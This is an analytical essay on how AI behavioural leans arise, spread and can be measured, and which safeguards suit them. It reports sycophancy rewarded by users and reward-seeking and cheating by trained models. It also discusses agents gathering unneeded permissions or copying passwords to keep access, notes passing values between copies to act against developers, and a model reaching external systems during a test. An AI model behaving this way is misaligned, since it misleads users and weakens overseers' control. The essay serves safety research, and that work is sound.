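In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson applies his argument to human-level AI systems and simulated human brains. He expects them to inherit norms from their makers, so their cultures could drift too. But he expects much stronger selection, because companies could create digital minds faster than the economy could grow. If regulation allowed this, digital minds' wages would soon fall to what they needed to keep running, and those with unhelpful norms could succumb to poverty much as peasants once did. He is less sure about variety: cheap communication would make their cultures more alike, but different groups might manage the transition to digital minds in different ways.

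If people force digital minds to keep human values, they can't form separate cultures, and Hanson thinks the whole civilization would go on drifting until the digital minds revolted. He considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is more hopeful, because people seem more willing to let capitalism govern AI systems than to let it govern more of human life. He thinks this could still fail if people love AI systems so much that they protect them from competition, or hate them so much that they tie them to human culture by law.

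Others fear the competition that Hanson hopes for. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. They expect that once machines can do the work better, organizations that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't, even if no AI system tries to gain power. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* calls cultural evolution that runs on AI an existential risk.

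Both sides expect competition to shape AI systems strongly, and they mainly disagree about whether people should welcome the result. Hanson wants a civilization that lasts and is willing to let digital minds change its values about as much as humans would have. Kulveit and colleagues want people to keep their influence. The conflict is clear from a reader's comment on Hanson's later post that the obvious adaptation for AI cultures would be to do without humans altogether.

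Hanson is right that control can reduce variety. If a law required every AI system to have the same values, a mistake in those values would affect all of them, and no differently designed system would exist for comparison. But human control doesn't always weaken selection. People who decide which systems to copy are also selecting, as in the dispute over domestication, and they can keep several designs.

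Control can also stop a tilt that competition would spread because someone other than the buyer bears the harm. Suppose some AI medical assistants tend to recommend unnecessary scans, and clinics earn money from each scan. Competition between clinics will then spread the tilt, but a regulator could stop the spread by banning it.

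## Feedback between AI behavior and the people and institutions that use it

The clinics that earn money from scans know what they want from AI systems, and competition shapes the systems to suit them. People and institutions also adapt to AI systems, and this can strengthen the tilt they adapted to, even if nobody intends it. Suppose an assistant tends to agree with its users. They get used to agreement and rate disagreement lower, the company trains the next version on those ratings, and that version agrees even more.

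Feedback between a model and its users can amplify a lean or let it fade. If each point of lean in the model shifts users by a points, and each point of shift in users moves the next model by b points, each cycle multiplies the lean by ab. A lean of 10 points grows to 15 and then 22.5 if ab = 1.5, but shrinks to 5 and then 2.5 if ab = 0.5. To show that a tilt reinforces itself, researchers therefore have to measure how strong these effects are as well as whether they exist.

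### Flattery that users reward

The best evidence that users reward a tilt concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 11,587 questions and statements about personal matters. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in all of these cases, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

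In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Compared with the critical group, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the responses 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model for similar questions 13% higher. In another experiment, people trusted a reply less when the researchers labeled it as coming from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

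In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), both chatbots were GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Without a neutral version, it is hard to tell how much of the preference came from liking flattery and how much from disliking condemnation. Participants also only said they would come back, and the researchers did not check whether they did.

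An incident at OpenAI provides evidence about how users' approval feeds back into training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

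Users' approval also helped the update get released. The small group who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and went with the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

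Users' existing taste for agreement is enough to explain what happened. It pushes each new version toward flattery by about the same amount, and other parts of training may limit this push. The loop would be more dangerous if flattery also made people want more flattery, because the push would then grow with each version. Cheng and colleagues measured people's preferences after a single conversation, so their experiments can't show whether flattery increases the desire for it over time.

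### People who learn an AI's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured both halves of a feedback loop on the same task. The researchers briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

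A new group then did the task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they had answered "more sad" half the time. By the last of six blocks of trials, their first answers were "more sad" 61% of the time. The network had amplified a 3-point bias to 15 points, and the new group had picked up 11 of those points, nearly four times the original bias.

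The bias did not grow when people took the network's place. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network but in 11% of disagreements with another person. Part of the difference came from the "AI" label, because people also became more biased when the researchers told them another person's answers came from an AI.

The network amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When the faces in a picture give little clue to what a person will answer, a network can improve its predictions by favoring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on two other sets of answers, each with the same 3-point bias. Its bias stayed at exactly 3 points when the answers were otherwise correct, but it classified every picture as "more sad" when they were random. If people also picked up three quarters of the bias from the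 network trained on otherwise correct answers, the bias would shrink from 3 points to about 2, and the feedback loop would fade.

How much of an AI's bias people adopt also varies with the task. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, alongside an algorithm that overstated it by about 25 points. Their own estimates rose by only 2 points, though the bias reached 5 points in a longer follow-up. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People can thus learn accuracy from an AI just as they learn bias, but they were less aware of learning the bias. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, when both had influenced them equally.

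Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they prompted it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing some of these images, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

### Sellers who write for machines

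Institutions can adapt to a tilt even if nobody's judgment changes. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between pairs of products, pairs of academic papers or pairs of films. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a model. Models often favor whichever option comes first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. They also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written each description.

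| Item | Models that chose GPT-4's description | People who chose GPT-4's description |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% |
| Academic paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film | 70% | 58% |

The large gap for products suggests that the models were responding to something other than quality as people see it. But only 13 research assistants supplied the human choices, about six for each kind of item, and there was no gap for film summaries by GPT-3.5. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out that professionals often write product descriptions and that academics put great effort into abstracts, so GPT-4 was not competing with careless writing.

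*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 of the choices and found no good evidence that each model recognizes its own prose. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than expected, given the text's appeal to all models and the chooser's general liking for model-written text. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, though the data can't rule out a preference of up to about 4 points. The shared taste was much stronger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so a buyer could not have avoided this lean by switching among them.

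Sellers have a reason to adapt to such a taste well before machines do most of the buying. Suppose the figures for products held for real customers, and a share a of customers let an AI assistant choose for them. GPT-4's description would then beat the human one with probability

0.89a + 0.36(1 − a),

which passes one half when a reaches about 26%. Beyond that point a seller does better with the machine's description, although nearly two thirds of the people who still choose for themselves prefer the other one. Laurito and colleagues worry that people who can't or won't pay for AI writing help would lose out.

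### Opinions that return with added confidence

AI can also change the opinions that people publish under their own names. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when Google's open model Gemma 3 edited people's posts on disputed topics to improve them, the average stance shifted in favor of every topic except atheism, where it shifted against. The models in the study tended to express a positive opinion of atheism but edited posts against it, so a developer who only asked a model for its opinion of atheism would have predicted the wrong direction. Later models may also learn from these edited posts, and a filter for machine-written text could miss them.

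In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modeled what could happen when people and an AI repeatedly learn from each other's beliefs. In the model, many users try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each makes a new, imprecise observation at every step. The weight λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The users don't realize that the AI's belief already includes their own, so they count the same evidence twice.

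With n users, each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the confidence in circulation by

n × λ₁ × λ₂.

For 100 users and weights of 0.2, the factor is 4, so the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new observations add only a fixed amount at each step. Early errors soon outweigh anything the users observe later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth, although it always does if the factor is 1 or less.

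This result depends heavily on how the AI combines users' reports. In the example, it adds up 100 reports as if they were independent evidence. If it averaged them, with a weight of 1/n for each user, the factor would be λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and conversations among users.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, which held opinions on a topic and consulted an "authority" that had read all the copies' opinions. On each of four topics, the opinions converged near one extreme. The simulation is weak evidence about people, since the same model played every part and the copies were told how much to trust the authority.

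The researchers also analyzed a year of real conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models. If feedback narrows people's ideas, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages should start falling faster when a new version replaces an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could study. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures declined, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

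The table separates what researchers have measured from what is still conjecture:

| Link | Measured | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Users reward flattery | Higher ratings after one conversation (Cheng and colleagues) | That exposure increases the taste for it |
| Ratings train flattery | A more sycophantic model after a change in rewards (OpenAI) | That the ratings were the main cause |
| People learn an AI's bias | Changes in their own later judgments (Glickman and Sharot) | That the changes last and make the next AI more biased |
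| Sellers adapt to models' taste | The taste itself (Laurito and colleagues) | That sellers respond and so strengthen the taste |
| Feedback narrows opinion | Less variety after some updates (Qiu and colleagues) | That feedback caused the decline |

None of these studies follows the feedback loop from one model, through its users, to the next model. A company with a popular chatbot could do so by randomly giving one group of users a slightly more agreeable version for several months. It could then train a successor on each group's ratings and compare how much the two successors flattered. If the one trained on ratings from users of the more agreeable version flattered more, the users' adaptation would have strengthened the tilt.

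### Copies that share a memory

A tilt may also spread between running copies of a model without training. Developers increasingly let AI agents keep notes that later copies can read, and even without such notes, agents that work in the same code or chat channels can read what others leave there. Alex Mallen, who co-wrote the behavioral selection model, argued in 2025 that an initially rare disposition could become common this way. In Mallen's example, an AI occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems and leaves a note that makes later copies care more about the issue. After many such notes, the copies might care enough to act against the developer.

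The coding agent that collects permissions shows how this could work for a tilt. Suppose the agent sometimes writes "ask for administrator rights at the start" in its shared notes. It reads each such note on 40 later jobs before someone deletes it, and on 4% of those jobs it writes another similar note. Each note leads to 1.6 more on average, so the habit spreads. If reviewers remove half of the notes before the agent reads them, the average falls to 0.8 and the habit dies out.

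Mallen worries most about AI systems that spread their values on purpose, because they would try to evade such reviews. He expects developers to catch most accidental misuse of memory, since it would visibly interfere with the agents' work. Tests before release could miss both deliberate spread and accidental misuse, because the change happens after release and may depend on a long history of notes that testers can't recreate.

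A critic replied that selection among notes would probably be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The model's parameters stay fixed, so a note has to influence a model that already behaves well. Notes that quickly promote their own spread should also outcompete notes that serve a long-term plan. The critic therefore expected shared memory to spread careless work or cheating rather than a desire for power. Mallen answered that in real use, unlike in most training, an agent's work continues to matter after each task, which makes long-term plans more natural.

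This dispute is about goals, and the critic's position gives little reason to worry less about tilts, because careless work and cheating can spread without a plan. Both sides were speculating, however, and Mallen knew of no clear real case when he made the argument.

### Personas that users pass on

Users can carry a pattern between conversations too. In September 2025 the writer Adele Lopez described "spiral personas", characters that appeared in long conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, and spoke mystically about spirals, recursion and awakening. Some users posted texts called "seeds" or "spores", which other people could paste into a chatbot to bring out a similar character. If that character encouraged its new user to post such a text, the pattern could keep spreading without any change to the model.

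This evidence is anecdotal. Lopez searched public posts for such cases, so we can't tell from the collection how common they were or how often a seed worked. The characters may also have resembled one another because they came from the same model, just as texts in separate chains of the telephone game drift toward the same attractor. To test whether the seeds mattered, researchers could give a model either a seed or an equally long mystical text by someone who had never seen a seed, and count how often the model suggested passing something on in each case.

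### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make the strongest case that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system seeks power. Their argument relies on the influence people have because institutions need their work, a need that is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these methods to weaken too once machines do the work.

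Most people earn money by working, and their spending influences what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that the share of output paid to workers stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, wages no longer give people this influence. Companies would still have good reasons to replace workers with AI, because AI systems are cheap to copy and can run day and night, while employing people involves payroll taxes and labor laws. People who expect machines to take over a profession may also stop training for it, giving employers even more reason to automate.

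People might live well for a long time on investments or government payments in a growing economy, while a shrinking part of that economy responds to their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Similar changes could affect culture and the state. If machines produce most art and provide companionship, human creators and friends have less influence on what people value. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to represent its citizens. It may also use AI to shape their beliefs, which would make it harder for them to organize.

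The argument does not require AI systems to have any particular tilt, but a tilt could affect where the lost influence goes. If companies let AI systems choose their suppliers, a preference for machine-written offers would direct orders to firms that had already automated. Laurito and colleagues, who include Kulveit, suggest that such a preference might gradually push human workers and traders to the margins of the economy, though they call this scenario speculative.

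Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressure comes from companies and governments, so Heylighen's argument that language models have no drives of their own doesn't rebut theirs.

A more direct objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Users and staff noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and OpenAI reversed it. But that case was unusually easy because the problem was visible in single conversations, one company controlled the model, and the previous version was ready to use. A country that had automated its factories and offices for 20 years would have no previous version to restore, and rising incomes might hide the loss of influence.

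Kulveit and colleagues add that the usual remedies could weaken together. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of those profits on influencing politicians and voters. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that correction will fail. People who lose their wages don't automatically lose their votes, and a majority without work would have a strong reason to tax AI profits and share them out. The evidence from oil-rich countries, where the state depends less on its citizens' work, is mixed. Several are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

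Competition among AI providers could also reduce these tilts. A company whose purchasing assistant overpays for well-written offers loses money, so it has a reason to seek a better assistant. Competition works less well against flattery because users like being flattered, and Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to fix it. Competition offers no protection where keeping people in charge costs more, because customers who switch to a cheaper provider then contribute to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

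The scenario also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If machines remained clearly worse than people at some essential kinds of work, companies and governments would still need people to do that work, and those people could still go on strike.

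## Which safeguards a tilt calls for

A developer who notices a lean in a model's behavior has to find out whether it serves a goal before choosing safeguards. If it does, the model may look for ways around them. If it is only a tilt, some safeguards that a goal-directed model could defeat will work well, and some burdensome ones may be unnecessary.

### Testing for a goal

The simplest way to find out is the obstacle test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in a grid one step at a time. Rotating the grid, mirroring it, or swapping the start and goal squares did not significantly change the model's performance, so it probably wasn't relying on a fixed route. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key and reached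 the goal in every run.

The model also made more mistakes in larger grids with more walls, and someone who counted only successes could take these mistakes for the lack of a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates inability from the lack of a goal by first measuring what a model can do. Suppose a task has three steps, and a model completes each step 90% of the time when doing it alone. If it used its full abilities, it would complete the whole task about 73% of the time, so a success rate of 50% would mean that it wasn't fully using them. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed in this sense. But the researchers assigned the goals, so this is little evidence about goals that a model might have acquired in training.

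Researchers can also change what a model believes about its rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They wanted to detect *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. In one example, a model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones.

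They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing some Python code, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* compares how often the two copies then wrote comprehensions:

grader gap = share when the grader prefers comprehensions − share when the grader prefers loops.

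A model with a fixed habit of writing comprehensions would write them equally often in both cases, so its gap would be zero. A model that always wrote what it predicted the grader would prefer would have a gap of 100 points. The documents give the grader and another authority conflicting preferences because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. In a test of honesty, whether a late version would break a promise to a supervisor also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers applied it to two open models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. With this training, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120b but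 changed much less in Kimi K2.5.

A model can also cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without pursuing reward. A gap near zero would fit such a habit, but it wouldn't rule out goals unrelated to grading. To test for those, researchers could similarly teach one copy of a purchasing assistant that a certain reseller stocks Norwood's goods and another copy that it doesn't, then make Norwood itself unavailable. If the assistant has the goal of buying Norwood's goods, the first copy should order from the reseller more often.

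### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Dennett accepts that a system has a desire if assuming so helps predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this test into a formula. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better that assumption predicts the system's behavior than random guessing does.

Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse turns toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its supposed utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. An imperfect cheese-seeker would turn toward the cheese with probability

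e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how reliably it acts on its goal. The value that fits this mouse best is β = ln 2, which gives 80%. Comparing the average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this hypothesis with that of a coin toss gives the score:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero.

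A mouse that always turned right out of habit would also score zero, because wanting cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin toss. But if the cheese were always on the right, this mouse would score 0.69, the same as a perfect cheese-seeker. The formula can distinguish a habit from a goal only if the situations vary enough that the two lead to different moves, so it doesn't replace the obstacle test.

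The score also depends on what the observer thinks the system might be trying to control. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for "trying" to take the actions it takes, much as every system maximizes Shah's utility function. An observer of the purchasing assistant should therefore look at whose goods arrive, not at which supplier's name is on the order. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can compute the score from records of behavior alone, because computing it requires trying out other policies in the same environment. The computation may also be infeasible for large problems, and their experiments used a grid of only 4 by 10 squares.

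In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. Someone playing tennis could play the same way whether they want to win the match or to win it by a certain margin, so an observer has to decide in advance how finely to describe the goal. When two mice compete for cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become intractable.

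This is a good reason to distrust any single number for how goal-directed a system is. But a developer choosing safeguards has the narrower question of whether this system will get around a particular block. An experiment can answer that without settling what goals, if any, the system has.

### Separating a lean from random error

A model that gives a bad answer once may give a good one the next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is consistent by asking the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into two parts:

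error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. If a model always picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question, its error is all bias, but if its wrong answers differ between attempts, much of the error is variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even across longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers expect that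 future AI failures will often look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Their results are less reassuring about tilts. They interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but a habit that serves no objective would also produce bias. The method also needs a correct answer for comparison, and they chose tasks where they believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that bias would dominate where training had rewarded the wrong thing. Sycophancy is a likely example, because users' ratings can reward agreement itself.

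Researchers have to repeat the measurement under different conditions to find out whether a tilt is stable, broad or self-reinforcing. Suppose an agent asks for unneeded permissions on 20% of programming jobs, 18% of travel bookings and 1% of translations. The tilt is fairly broad, but it seems to depend on having tools. If the rate for programming is still 19% after further training on unrelated tasks, the tilt is also stable under at least that kind of training.

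Testing whether a tilt reinforces itself requires comparing successor models. Suppose a model trained partly on the agent's outputs makes unneeded requests on 26% of programming jobs, while an otherwise identical model trained without those outputs makes them on 20%. If each model is tested on 1,000 jobs, random variation in which jobs are chosen would rarely produce a 6-point gap. Random variation in training still might, as it apparently did in some of Roe and colleagues' experiments, so the researchers would need to train several successors of each kind.

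### Why a shared lean adds up

Suppose AI systems make a billion decisions a week, and some fault has a 0.5% chance of altering each one. It then alters 5 million decisions. If the fault is a common lean, all 5 million go the same way, perhaps toward one supplier. If each altered decision is equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel out, and the typical net shift is only

√5,000,000 ≈ 2,200.

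The two faults alter the same number of decisions, but the lean has a net effect more than 2,000 times as large. Even if only 50.5% of the altered decisions go one way and the rest go the other, the net shift is 50,000, which is still more than 20 times what chance would typically produce.

For the same reason, errors that look random one at a time can be systematic in total. Suppose variance makes up 99% of a model's error on a single decision and squared bias makes up 1%. Over N decisions with independent random errors, the variance of the total grows in proportion to N, but its squared bias grows in proportion to N². The share of variance in the total error is then

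0.99N / (0.99N + 0.01N²).

For 10,000 decisions, this is about 1%.

Cancellation helps only where people care about the total. If random errors give 2.5 million patients too high a dose and 2.5 million too low a dose, the average dose is right but all 5 million get the wrong one. A shared lean is a special problem for things that depend on totals, such as market shares, prices and public opinion. It also matters for security, because when every system has the same weakness, one kind of attack can work against all of them.

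### Measures that suit a tilt

Propensity tests suit tilts because a tilt gives a model no reason to behave differently during a test. Ordinary statistics therefore apply to the results. If a model does something harmful on 0.5% of jobs, there is a 99% chance that it will do so at least once in 1,000 realistic test jobs.

A tilt is harder to find when each choice looks reasonable by itself. If a new version of a shopping assistant moves 0.5% of all orders from one supplier to another, a developer may need about 180,000 orders from each version to be confident of the difference. Few companies would run a test that large to check for one tilt.

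Staged release can supply the numbers. A developer who gave the new version 1% of a billion weekly decisions would collect 10 million in the first week. The lean would alter 50,000 decisions that week instead of 5 million. A planner might behave well until its release was complete, but a tilt doesn't lead a model to wait. The developer still has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured whether users liked it, which was a poor test for flattery because users liked being flattered. A short trial will also miss effects that build up slowly as users adapt.

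After release, developers need to monitor totals. Each order will look sensible on its own, but a count by supplier can show that a new version has changed the pattern. Close review of single actions matters more for a planner, since one action may be enough to cause the harm and would hardly affect a total.

Rollback is easier with a tilt than with a goal because a tilt gives the model no reason to resist. It works only if an earlier version lacks the tilt, so developers should keep old versions and record how strongly each one shows it. Restoring an old model doesn't undo what the tilt has already changed. Users may have got used to flattery, and text from the withdrawn model may already be in the next one's training data.

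Data filtering can keep a tilt out of later models, except where subliminal learning carries it through text that looks clean.

Variety among models helps if they lean in different directions. Suppose five equally popular families make the billion decisions, and each leans one way or the other at random. The typical net shift falls from 5 million to 5 million / √5, or about 2.2 million. Asking one model many times doesn't have the same effect. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers but bias stayed the same. Different companies' models may not differ enough to help. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get more capable, and models from several companies already share a preference for Google's services. No single developer can provide variety, so it depends on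 large customers and regulators.

### Measures that matter mainly against a planner

Tests for concealment check whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, or deliberately underperforms to seem less capable. A tilt alone gives a model no reason to do either. Tests for tilts still have to resemble real use, because a tilt may appear only in situations the tests leave out.

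The one exception is when developers keep retraining models until they pass a certain test. This may select for models that pass the test and still show the tilt elsewhere. A second test that nobody uses for training or for choosing between models can reveal this, and it takes much less work than a search for deception.

Containment means running a model without access to outside networks or powerful tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Measures this disruptive make sense for a system that might try to escape. They would not help with a flattering chatbot, which harms its intended users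 in ordinary conversations.

Threat modeling and audits are useful for both planners and tilts, but people have to look for different things in each. With a planner, they try to imagine routes to harm that the system has not taken yet and search its internal activity for signs of a hidden aim. With a tilt, they can start from behavior they have already seen, estimate its total effect across all users, and work out who might adapt to it. The most useful thing to audit is often the reward that produced the tilt.

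Tests sometimes can't settle whether a tilt serves a goal. If such a tilt could do severe harm, developers should use the safeguards for goals as well as those for habits, because mistaking a goal-driven tilt for a habit is more dangerous than the reverse.

### Three cases

The measures fit differently for a harmless verbal habit, for sycophancy and for a habit of acquiring unneeded access:

| | Verbal habit | Sycophancy | Unneeded access |
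|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Annoyance | Worse decisions by many users | More damage from attacks and mistakes |
| What to measure | Word counts in each version | Agreement with users who are wrong | Permissions requested, unused and kept |
| Reason to block a release | No | Yes, above a set level | Yes, if the agent can reach important systems |
| Containment | Unnecessary | Of little use | Limited permissions that expire |

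The habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins was stable and broad and may have reinforced itself, but it did almost no harm, so it didn't call for the full set of safeguards built for goals. It was still worth tracing to its source, because the kind of faulty reward that spread it could also spread a more harmful habit.

Sycophancy does more harm, and many users like it. A developer should therefore set a limit on it before release and keep to that limit even if users in a trial are pleased. Isolation and elaborate tests for concealment seem unnecessary for simple flattery. A reward-seeking model, however, might stop flattering only while it believes a grader penalizes flattery. Measuring its grader gap for flattery would show whether a good score on a sycophancy test is likely to last.

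The grid experiment is a small example of the third case. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, GPT-OSS-20B still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71% against 76%). This is only one small model in a simple game, but an agent could plausibly learn that keys are generally worth having.

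Permissions that expire are a good safeguard against such a habit. If each of the coding agent's unneeded permissions expired after 30 days, it would never have more than about 43, instead of 520 after a year. Expiry also works as an obstacle test. When a permission expires, an agent with only a habit keeps working or asks for it again in the usual way. An agent that copies a password beforehand or creates a second account is protecting its access, and its developers should treat it as a planner.

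### What can block a release today

Companies that follow the European Commission's code of practice have to test their models' propensities, including both tilts and goals, and describe them in a report before release. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. The code's suggested safeguards include widening access gradually and filtering out training data that could cause bad propensities.

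Propensities play a smaller part in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Companies normally have to define risk levels by capabilities, though they "may additionally incorporate model propensities". They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation as *strategic* distortion of people's behavior or beliefs, which may not cover flattery that serves no strategy. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to public mental health and democratic processes, so sycophancy could count as one of those. But the risk must be specific to highly capable models. A tilt that weaker models share might therefore fall outside the code even if it affects more people.

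Before the GPT-4o incident, according to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress. After the incident, the company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. The new policy gives tilts nearly the same standing as other safety risks.

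OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is narrower, covering severe harm from new capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. An internal group reviews what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI was preparing another version of this framework in August 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, covers the same four risks as the European code. Neither framework has a separate category for sycophancy, so whether it blocks a release depends mainly on the promise OpenAI made after the incident.

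GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy also began by setting required safeguards for each level of capability, and that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for regular Risk Reports and external review of them. Anthropic's first Risk Report concentrated on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". A tilt would presumably matter there if it contributed to one of those risks, but not merely because it was stable and widespread.

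### Whether a wider category wastes effort

Anthropic's narrow focus suggests a serious objection to treating every tilt as a safety problem. Safety researchers have limited time and would spend some of it on harmless habits such as the goblins. Wider testing also produces more false alarms. Romero and colleagues' test questions cover 28 propensities in ten contexts each, or 280 comparisons between an old model and a new one. If researchers flagged every difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, they would get about 14 false alarms even if the two models had identical propensities. Companies might also prefer to fix harmless habits, because these are easier to fix than hidden goals and still look like progress on safety.

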